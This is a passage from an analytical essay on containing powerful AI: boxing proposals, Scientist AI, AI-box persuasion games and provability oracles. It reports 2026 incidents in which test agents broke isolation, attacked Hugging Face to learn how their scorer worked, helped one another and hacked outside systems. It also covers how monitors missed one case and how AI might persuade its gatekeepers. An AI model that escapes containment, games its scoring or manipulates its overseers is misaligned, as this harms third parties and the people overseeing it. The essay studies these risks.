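The result assumes that no information leaves the sealed room and that nobody tampers with the computer. It also assumes that BoMAI's collection of theories includes the true theory of the world, so the collection must be enormous and BoMAI must simulate the whole world many times over. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run BoMAI. They also assume that every sufficiently accurate theory with the dangerous feature needs more memory than the true one. Among the better-performing entries on a public leaderboard for learning programs, they found that those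 dealing with larger environments used more memory, but they present this only to show that the assumption can be tested.

The theorem guarantees safety only eventually, which is a serious limitation for a box. It gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe, and one bad episode with a very capable system might be enough. Making β smaller helps exclude the dangerous theories, but it also favours theories too simple to be true, which BoMAI then needs more experience to reject. BoMAI also differs from any system people can build. It maximizes its episode's reward by definition, but a trained language model may not.

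Even if everything works and BoMAI seeks power only inside the box, the operator is in there with it. The operator types the reward, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and it has to be correct only when the operator could catch a mistake. Cohen and colleagues don't count this as a dangerous failure, because people can correct it by trial and error. They suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. This is reasonable for a proposal that people can test easily, but it offers less protection if they act on a faulty one before asking for the counterargument.

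### Scientist AI

BoMAI is still an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes building a system without goals, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the data it receives, and the other uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. If the system has no goals of its own, it has no reason to leave.

The paper offers several safeguards in case an agent develops inside the system anyway. As with the Predictor described earlier, training doesn't depend on how the system's answers affect the world. The training objective also has a single best solution, so a hidden preference can't affect which of several equally good solutions the system learns. Users can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. The counterfactual Oracle gets the same effect by occasionally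 hiding a real answer and scoring it. An imagined world produces no results to score, so users would have to trust that the system's theories still hold there.

Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because training would bring it closer to that single best solution. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. But every real system stops short of the best solution, and the argument doesn't show what such a system will be like. The 2025 paper makes its case without equations, and the Predictor is a later, more exact version of the plan.

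Mathematics is a good test of the idea. A Scientist AI could estimate the probability that a theorem is true, but a proof checker requires a proof. A person or program has to choose which intermediate results to try, and this is the goal-directed part of mathematics that worried Yudkowsky. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem with scientific experiments, and argue that people can turn probability estimates into good experimental designs without using an agent. In a prover, a simple search program could use the Scientist AI's estimates to pick and try the step most likely to lead to a proof. The combined system would pursue a goal, but the part that models the world would only answer questions. The safety of this design depends on how much the search program can do by itself, and whether the design is powerful enough is an open question.

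Bengio and colleagues also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the probability was too high. Keepers could use it to watch a general model inside a box. They would then rely on the guardrail as well as the box, and no longer on the assumption that the model has no reason to leave.

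### When the test was the reason to leave

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far about why real systems leave a box. In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the evaluator METR and wrote the full report that Greenblatt's post summarizes. They found that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

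The designers had mistakenly given many of these agents exercises that were impossible as set. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

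An AI classifier sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had some interest in the scorer, and classified this as the main motive for about 60. For roughly 30 more, it classified the main motive as finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but after reading the records themselves, they also thought interest in the scorer was the main motive.

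All three premises failed here. The agents couldn't complete the exercises inside, and they thought that information from outside would help. They had also shifted from trying to solve the exercises to trying to score well on them. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The classifier found that 21 of the 100 agents wanted to help other agents, although nobody had told them to cooperate. In related experiments, several agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, and one reasoned that it would be altruistic to help even though its own run would end before the results arrived. An agent that cared only about the current episode's reward, as BoMAI does, would have had no reason to help.

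Anthropic's cases involved no cooperation. The company's September alignment assessment added a fourth incident to the three it had disclosed in July, for a total of seven test runs. As in the earlier cases, the model had an internet connection although it had been told it didn't. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

At first Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing a narrow task. Researchers reran the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model carried on much as before and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous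 proof. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorized.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise. Some tried to stop, and in the fourth incident the model broke into outside systems after finding that it could not abort the task. The models got out because their task seemed to continue outside, not because they had set out to escape.

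The evidence about motives in both investigations is imperfect because it comes largely from what the models wrote while working. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on a model's stated beliefs. But neither investigation found a system that wanted freedom or power for its own sake, and the systems left because of the work people had given them.

The kind of work mattered too. Proving theorems doesn't require contacting another computer, so a simple monitor can treat any attempt to do so as an alarm. In a hacking exercise, the assignment is to break into a computer, and whether a target is permitted depends on whether someone has given permission. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the model's surroundings as simulated. The company searched about 481 million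 records for similar cases, including many from tests and training unrelated to security. It found none as serious outside the security exercises, and it considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that as agents become more capable, better security alone won't prevent more incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Both could be right, since Anthropic's models already had an open connection, while OpenAI's agents had to find a way out.

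Keepers can remove some of the motive to leave by putting everything the task needs inside the box, including the scorer, and by telling the system exactly how the scoring works. The provability oracle suits this approach because its checker is inside the box and the prover can know the scoring rule. A prover might still attack the checker, but it would have no reason to search other people's computers for the rules.

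A prover given a statement that has no proof would be in the same position as the agents given impossible exercises. Its operators can accept a 0 as an ordinary result and let it stop at any time. But if its developers rewarded only 1s in training, they may already have taught it to keep looking for another way to get one.

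## The people who read the output

Even when a system has everything it needs inside the box, someone still has to read its output. For BoMAI, that is the operator in its sealed room. In an imaginary exchange that Yudkowsky wrote in 2002, one speaker wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single line to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other answers that "Humans are not secure," so securing the box makes no difference.

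The gatekeeper is part of the box, like the walls. Engineers can test a wall until it breaks and learn roughly what it will withstand, but nobody has comparable figures for how well a person can resist persuasion by text from a machine that may be cleverer than she is.

### What the gatekeeper reads

How far a task exposes the gatekeeper depends on what she reads and whether the system can see her reaction. If the engineer with the two bridge designs discusses them freely with the system, for example, it learns about her from her replies and can try a different argument whenever one fails. If she asks for a written report instead, the system has to write it before seeing any reaction, although it can still choose what to stress and what to leave out.

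A system that can output only a number can't give its reader an argument. It could still mislead an engineer by reporting that a bridge will last 80 years when its own estimate is 40, and she might order the wrong steel, but a number is unlikely to win her sympathy. If only a program reads the result, as in the provability oracle, the system has no person to persuade.

This order roughly follows output freedom. The bridge with ten adjustable dimensions had 30 bits of output freedom, but a list of dimensions is unlikely to persuade anyone. A system that could send one of 1,000 prepared sentences would have only about 10 bits, yet one of those sentences might change a reader's mind. Very short answers may only delay manipulation. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that an Oracle limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would take considerably longer to manipulate its keepers.

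### The AI-box experiments

At the end of Yudkowsky's imaginary exchange, the first speaker insists that nothing a machine could say would make him release it, and the second bets against him and offers to play the machine. Yudkowsky then played this game with real people. Two players talk by text for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

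In March 2002, Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper against Yudkowsky, who played the AI. Russell would have received $10 for keeping him confined, but let him out. David McFadzean also let him out in July, with $20 at stake. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki entry, quotes Yudkowsky on three later games with stakes of up to $5,000. He won the first and lost the next two, so gatekeepers released him in three of the five games.

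Yudkowsky wrote down detailed rules after the second game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including being illogical or stepping out of character. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily. It doesn't count if the gatekeeper is tricked into typing the words, or accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to get loose. The game tests only whether a gatekeeper will open the box, not what a system might achieve through its answers.

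Other rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than it would have to be in reality. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult anyone. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players pretend that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of any test, so a gatekeeper who tests a promised cure learns only what the AI player chooses to report.

Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games without a time limit. Bloom and Multicore report that he and Yudkowsky each won many games but not all of them. Corwin approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him.

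The fullest published accounts come from a player called Tuxedage, who played the AI four times and won once. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes that win, against SoundLogic, an experienced gatekeeper who had never lost. For the second win in the title, Tuxedage played the gatekeeper and talked the AI player into giving up and staying in the box. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* then reports two losses as the AI, one after two and a half hours and the other after five, and gives Tuxedage's overall record as three wins and three losses.

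The players were bad at predicting these results. SoundLogic at first put the chance of losing at 1%, then raised it to 10% after hearing about earlier games. Tuxedage put the chances of winning the next two games at 90% and 85%, and lost both. Alexei, the gatekeeper in the first of them, had thought he couldn't lose because he couldn't imagine an argument that would persuade him. He won, but decided that this was a terrible way to estimate the odds. Yudkowsky had written in a 2002 mailing-list message that the experiment was meant to show people who reasoned much like this that they were wrong.

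When a reader later asked whether SoundLogic still agreed with the release, SoundLogic said no, and described the agreement as a phase that had lasted quite a while rather than a momentary lapse. A real gatekeeper could have waited for the phase to pass. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of another loss for the AI player, argued that a sensible gatekeeper faced with a plausible argument would think about it overnight and ask some other smart people.

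### How much the games prove

Almost nobody outside the games knows what the players said. Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret so that people couldn't read them and conclude that they would never have been convinced. He has a point, because an AI player may tailor an argument to one gatekeeper, so another reader's indifference to it proves little. But the secrecy also prevents readers from judging whether the gatekeepers gave in to something a careful professional would have resisted. One reader of Tuxedage's posts was inclined to think that the players had made the games up. Tuxedage did let third parties read some of the logs, and they confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

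The players were also few and unusual. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Tuxedage chose the last two opponents by taking the highest bids. Some gatekeepers found the game harrowing, and at least one found it uninteresting. Despite the win, Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default.

The results are hard to interpret because a human played the AI. A superhuman system would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, so his wins might understate the danger. They might also overstate it, because his gatekeepers knew they weren't releasing a real AI, and most people would be more careful with one. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are good evidence against the claim that nobody could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper to release an AI, but very weak evidence of how often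 it would happen.

### Measured against debating champions

Researchers have since measured how well real AI systems persuade people, though not how well they persuade people to release them from confinement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to change their minds, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about something unrelated.

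| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize. They were also coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. They gained about a point from the coaching, but that could have been chance.

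Limiting the AI worked better. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

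This comes closest to measuring how the form of a task exposes a gatekeeper. Shorter, slower messages reduced the effect by about 4 points, to nearly 10. The system could still hold a conversation, so a task that allows none might reduce the effect considerably more, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test one.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, though some of the canvassers worked for a firm that had collected money for the same charity for years. Giving away part of a pound is an easy decision, and the results might be different for a large or dangerous one.

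When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

A gatekeeper who works with a system every day might worry more about slow influence than about a single conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested slow influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four ordinary weeks, they randomly assigned some users to a version that argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject at the end of the study.

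Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. A finer, three-question scale showed a slight shift. A single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended.

The covert version raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who were likely to give it more chances to bring up basic income had more than twice as many of these exchanges as those likely to give it few, but their views shifted no more.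 Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and were less willing to keep using it.

The lack of openings is encouraging for anyone boxing a system with a narrow task. An engineer who asks only about bridges gives the system few natural occasions to argue for its release, and she would notice if it tried. But the finding is much less reassuring about slanted advice, because a system trying to get her to choose a particular bridge can argue for it in every answer, without having to bring up a subject she hadn't asked about, as the chatbot did.

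### A gatekeeper who expects manipulation

Neither study tested a trained gatekeeper who expects manipulation and has instructions to keep the box shut. The participants were ordinary people discussing policies on which a reasonable person might change sides. A gatekeeper doesn't need to win the argument, or even have an opinion, as long as she follows her instructions. Both studies also used persuasive systems that were following researchers' instructions rather than pursuing their own aims.

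Some of the evidence bears on whether forewarning helps. Velez and colleagues found that people readily recognized the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, but it still persuaded them. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-generated made no difference to its effect. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that telling people AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut political persuasion by about half.

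A gatekeeper with weeks of training might do better still, or might become overconfident, as several players of the box game were. Keepers can depend less on her resistance by separating the person who reads the output from the people who can order a release. They can also require a delay between the reading and the decision, since regretting a release does not reverse it. The fading effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured and SoundLogic's change of mind both suggest that a delay would help.

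Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he had no time to run them. None of these studies tried anything similar with a real AI. A committee would also give little protection against a slanted report if all its members read the same one and none could check it.

### A system that has never learned about people

Another way to protect gatekeepers is to keep the system ignorant of them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urge researchers to put more effort into AI that works without human models, meaning anything a system learns that lets it predict what people do or approve of. They think modelling people is so close to manipulating them that a small design mistake could turn one into the other.

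Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI knows about its reviewers. In their example, developers ask an AI to design a city's transport system, and the result looks good, with plenty of supporting evidence. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about its reviewers, looking good is a fairly reliable sign that the design is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, the design may please them without being good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

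Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they accept 45 good and 5 bad, so 90% of the accepted designs are good. An AI that knew what reviewers overlook could get 90% of its bad designs accepted too. The reviewers would then accept 45 good and 45 bad designs, and an accepted design would be no more likely to be good than a rejected one.

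Ignorance doesn't remove the problem entirely. If reviewers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they may eventually accept a version whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, not every time the system looks for an answer.

Keeping a system ignorant of people has serious drawbacks. People's wishes are hard to write down in full, and a system that knows nothing about people can't fill in what they forgot to specify. The problem of designing a transport system is hard even to state without describing the people it serves. People who train a system by judging its reasoning may teach it about themselves, so keeping it ignorant could mean giving up a useful form of oversight. It would also mean giving up ordinary human text as training material, and the strongest AI mathematicians of 2026 are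 general language models that learned from such text.

A system that starts out ignorant of people might learn about them from its tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even seemingly independent tasks, such as puzzles, reveal at least a little about the people who set them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is more pessimistic, arguing that a superintelligent Oracle could deduce huge amounts from any question and that its keepers couldn't know how much they had revealed. For example, the loads a staircase must bear would suggest how heavy its users are, and its step height would suggest how long their legs are.

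Knowing the length of people's legs is far from knowing what would persuade a particular engineer, and neither paper estimates how much a system could work out. The risk probably grows with use if the system learns from the verdicts on its designs, because each verdict also gives it information about the reviewers. A theorem prover whose proofs go only to a checker avoids most of this risk, since no person judges its work. But Kumar and Garrabrant use theorem proving as their example of a task whose solution might be of little help, because they don't see how people would get from a superhuman prover to a better future.

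## Whether a task safe enough to box is worth doing

Kumar and Garrabrant's doubt about theorem proving applies to restricted tasks in general. Keepers can make a boxed system safer by limiting what its output can change. It would be safest if nobody read its answers, but then it would be useless. It is less clear how much usefulness keepers must give up for each gain in safety, or whether they must always give up any.

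### When a useful answer is also a dangerous one

When nobody can check an Oracle's answer, the possible benefit and the possible harm grow together. Suppose a city has to choose between two flood barriers that cost the same. One will prevent £100 million more damage than the other, but the engineers can't tell which. If they toss a coin, they will save £50 million of that on average. An honest Oracle could identify the better barrier with a one-bit answer and save them the full £100 million, so its answer is worth £50 million. If they trusted a hostile Oracle, they would choose the worse barrier and be £50 million worse off than with the coin toss. If the barriers differed by only £1,000, the Oracle could gain or lose them £500 at most.

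Now suppose the engineers accept an answer only if it comes with a proof, and otherwise toss the coin. An honest answer is still worth £50 million, but a hostile Oracle can no longer trick them into choosing the wrong barrier. The worst it can do is stay silent, which leaves the city no worse off than it would be without the Oracle.

An output that can't affect any decision is always useless, but a useful output doesn't have to give a hostile system much power. An output is useful to the extent that people do better once they know the right answer. The system's power depends on how free it is to choose what to output, and checking reduces that freedom without making the right answer less valuable.

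The other half is still usually true, because people can seldom check the answers they most want. A proof about the flood barriers, like one about a bridge, would be only as reliable as the mathematical model behind it.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob makes a different comparison, between an Oracle and a genie that can act in the world. A restriction reduces what people gain if the project succeeds, so it has to make success likely enough to compensate. Suppose a genie has a 10% chance of working as intended and would end the danger from AI if it did. If an Oracle has a 20% chance of working but would end the danger in only a quarter of those cases, its overall chance of ending the danger is 5%. The Oracle's keepers could regain the lost usefulness by asking it to design a genie, but that would also bring back the danger.

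These figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out how much worse one failure could be than the other. A genie that goes wrong might kill everyone, while an Oracle that goes wrong might leave people able to try again. Bob can ignore this difference only if the world will be lost anyway unless somebody ends the danger soon.

### The pivotal-act standard

Yudkowsky does believe something close to that, which is why he judges proposals by whether they would make a pivotal act possible. He deliberately defined the term narrowly, because otherwise people could defend almost any project as a contribution to some large common good. A theorem prover would count because it would advance mathematics, which is relevant to making AI safe. By the same reasoning, Google Maps would count because it helps researchers drive to work faster.

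He compares the future to a deck of cards that somebody deals until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that improved the odds by a single percentage point, from 50% to 51%, would be well worth having, but he would not call it pivotal.

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) explains why he sets the bar so high. He expects that two years after the first group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to. He writes that "a sponge is very passively safe", but that building one won't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He calls this the safe-but-useless tradeoff, and concludes that "There are no pivotal weak acts". In his view, an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason could not stop everyone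 else from building dangerous AI.

That conclusion doesn't fully apply to the provability oracle. The prover inside Alice's box may be extremely powerful, and the design relies on limiting its output to one checked bit. To dismiss the oracle, Bob has to argue separately that proofs are not what people need.

Alice says that her machine could advance mathematics by more than people could in two hundred years. Bob answers from the experience of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He says its researchers spent most of their effort thinking up theorems. Once they knew exactly which theorem they wanted, they almost never had to wait more than perhaps seven days for a proof. If Alice's machine had been available from the beginning, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

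If a group spends 90% of its time deciding what to prove and 10% proving it, a machine that proves everything instantly makes the group about 11% faster. If the proportions are reversed, the machine makes the group ten times as fast. Bob's estimate describes one institute that worked on problems nobody had yet stated precisely, so it is weak evidence about people who already have exact specifications, such as those who verify software.

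Yudkowsky would have been glad to find a task that was both safe enough to box and worth doing. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked him whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if a pivotal act needed only proofs, which nobody had to explain to people, pursuing it "would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research". *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes a later remark in which he said of such an act, "I would pivot there!"

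He thought the world was far from meeting that condition. To illustrate, he imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory. Nobody is known to be offering anything comparable for a theorem.

Ngo suggested a more realistic goal, an AI that makes progress on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims people intend, faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would require a system that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than engineering. He thought it had little in common with proving one hard theorem. Ngo thought an AI could probably help with alignment while still being far from able to take over the world. If he is right, a boxed system could be worth having without a pivotal theorem, but it would have to send out ideas and explanations,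 not just a single bit.

### What people have proposed to ask a boxed prover

Fischer's 2022 proposal lists several things that keepers could ask a boxed prover for. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, by the pseudonymous azsantosk, describes a plan in three stages. A prover would first help to earn a very large sum ($100 billion or more in an earlier version). The money would then pay for an international organisation to find dangerous AI research, and the organisation would finally win support for a ban.

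A third proposal, *Provably safe systems* (2023), argues that people could let powerful AI write safety proofs and use a checker to validate them. People could then trust protected machines to design and carry out actions with such proofs.

These uses differ greatly in what people would have to write down before asking.

| Proposed use | What people must specify first | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prove known conjectures, write software to a specification, break ciphers | Little, because the statement, specification or cipher already exists in exact form | Fischer; azsantosk for ciphers |
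| Improve parts of AI systems | A measure of how well a part performs | Fischer |
| Earn money in finance, energy or materials | A formal question whose answer is worth money | azsantosk |
| Find AI designs that people can understand | A mathematical definition of "understandable" | Fischer |
| Design molecular machines | The relevant physics and the machine's function, in formal terms | Fischer |
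| Prove that a machine is safe | A definition of "safe" and an accurate model of the machine | *Provably safe systems* |
| Win support for a ban on dangerous research | Nothing that a theorem could settle | azsantosk |

Fischer mostly rates the uses that are easier to specify as less likely to be pivotal. He thinks the uses in the first row are clearly possible but probably not pivotal, and that improving AI parts is probably possible but not pivotal. He thinks molecular machines would clearly be pivotal, but he doesn't know whether anyone could specify them. He is also unsure whether people could specify understandable AI designs, which he thinks might be pivotal.

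The easy requests mostly bring money, power or stronger AI. Fischer warns that news of such a prover would probably attract more investment into AI capabilities, so a project meant to reduce the danger could hasten it.

This supports a modified version of Bob's claim. People lack definitions even more than they lack theorems, and a prover's one-bit output can't show whether a definition captures what they meant.

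The plan to earn money first has a similar gap. One reader objected that it was two plans, one to make money and one to save the world with it, and that many clever people were already looking for ways to make money. The reader thought a billionaire or a government was more likely to pay, and azsantosk agreed. Another reader warned that anyone earning $100 billion from such a system would attract people trying to copy it. The author replied that a shielded room with no internet connection would probably stop everyone except a state.

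Stopping dangerous research is the part of the plan that would make it pivotal, but azsantosk admits to having thought about that part least. It depends on persuading governments, which a prover's proofs can't do.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Alice's example of a useful question was whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Bob asked how the answer would save the world. Alpöge and Claude proved a stronger form, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, so people can compare Bob's scepticism with what followed.

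Mathematicians received something close to the output of Alice's machine. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's attempts to get a readable proof from Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code and a four-page announcement. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the code passed several independent checks. People therefore know that the hypothesis is true but not how or why.

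That one bit has value because mathematicians had proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the "if" is no longer needed. But Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an earlier AI result already had most of the consequences for number theory. That result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, limits how far certain solutions of an equation can lie from the line on which the full hypothesis places them.

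Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have unpacked that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. For the full hypothesis, Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. Alpöge expects people to greatly simplify the argument soon. Either way, mathematicians still want something from the proof itself, which Alice's design would destroy. They could get more value by reading it, but a hostile prover could then choose what they read.

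OpenAI's release in October is a broader test because it covered many problems at once. It contained 722 papers, and Xena reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's paid services. According to Quanta Magazine, almost all the results came from a simple prompt. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

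Proofs have become easy to produce for many problems that mathematicians had already stated. If Bob is right, this should help mathematics enormously and safety research very little. OpenAI says it aims to advance mathematics and equip scientists, and does not mention safety research. None of these accounts of the Riemann proof reports a benefit to safety research either. This only weakly supports Bob's view, because a few weeks is a short time for any such benefit to appear and nobody seems to have measured it.

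A small counterexample is Claude's proof that Lean's con-leche kernel can never accept a contradiction, which made Lean safer to use with untrusted provers. It shows that some safety work does consist of well-defined theorems, though it is consistent with Bob's reasoning because the developers knew exactly what they wanted to prove.

An older forum post, *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, considered the same benefits and risks. The author hoped that better proving tools would make the motives of AI systems easier to understand, as mathematics had done for software and engineering. But the author saw no way to limit which problems superhuman mathematical reasoning could solve, and could not rule out that it would extend to pursuing goals in the real world.

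So far, the evidence of growing capability is much clearer than the evidence of better understanding. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, three months before the successful one. In between, an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes this as only the second solution of a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind its October results. The theorems may have added little to what AI can do, but the models that proved them are useful for much else.

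Nobody ran these systems as one-bit provers, so the results are evidence about how useful proofs are but don't test whether a box would contain a hostile prover.

People could also ask AI to supply the theorems and definitions they lack, but that would give the system back the choices Alice had taken away. Rushing the work could do harm even if the system were not hostile. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a coordinated effort to put mathematics into a form machines can check, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

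### Correct answers that do harm

A box can confine a system perfectly and still let out dangerous information. For example, a system that correctly reports a weakness in a lock has not escaped, and it may have had no choice about what to report. The harm depends on who learns of the weakness and what they do with it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models at each company had independently turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so they were present from the start. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers and pose no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) takes the statement as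 a strong sign that cryptography is not about to collapse.

The precautions in the statement are mostly about secrecy, because the danger is that other people could use the findings. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement describes no escape or hostile act by a model.

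Output freedom does not measure this kind of danger. A mathematical weakness is the same whether a friendly or a hostile system finds it, and a checker that confirms the finding makes it more useful to an attacker. Before asking, keepers have to decide whether they want the answer to exist and who may see it. A box can help by keeping the answer among a few people, but this protects the public from the readers of the output rather than from the system.

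Although the statement names no algorithms, revealing that weaknesses exist gives organisations a reason to replace old cryptography and lets attackers know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the newer standards, but now aim to finish by the first half of 2027. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories could make similar discoveries. Both arguments depend on defenders moving faster than attackers.

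According to azsantosk, the first and most obvious way for a boxed prover to help an intelligence organisation was to attack widely used cryptography. Fischer counted breaking ciphers among the uses that were possible but probably not pivotal. The announced discovery fits Fischer's judgement so far, because it has changed government advice and company plans but has not ended the danger from AI.

### When a box only has to make testing safer

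The pivotal-act standard has critics who share many of Yudkowsky's fears. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity but calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI could reduce the risk in many ways, such as by advancing alignment research or demonstrating the danger convincingly, and that "no particular act needs to be pivotal". He also expects AI to become useful for alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

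Christiano adds that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. If so, there should be many tasks like the flood barriers with a proof, where people gain from the answer and a hostile system gains little. But a system familiar with its reviewers can exploit what they overlook. Christiano's examples also concern aligned AI, and the keepers of a box can't assume theirs is aligned.

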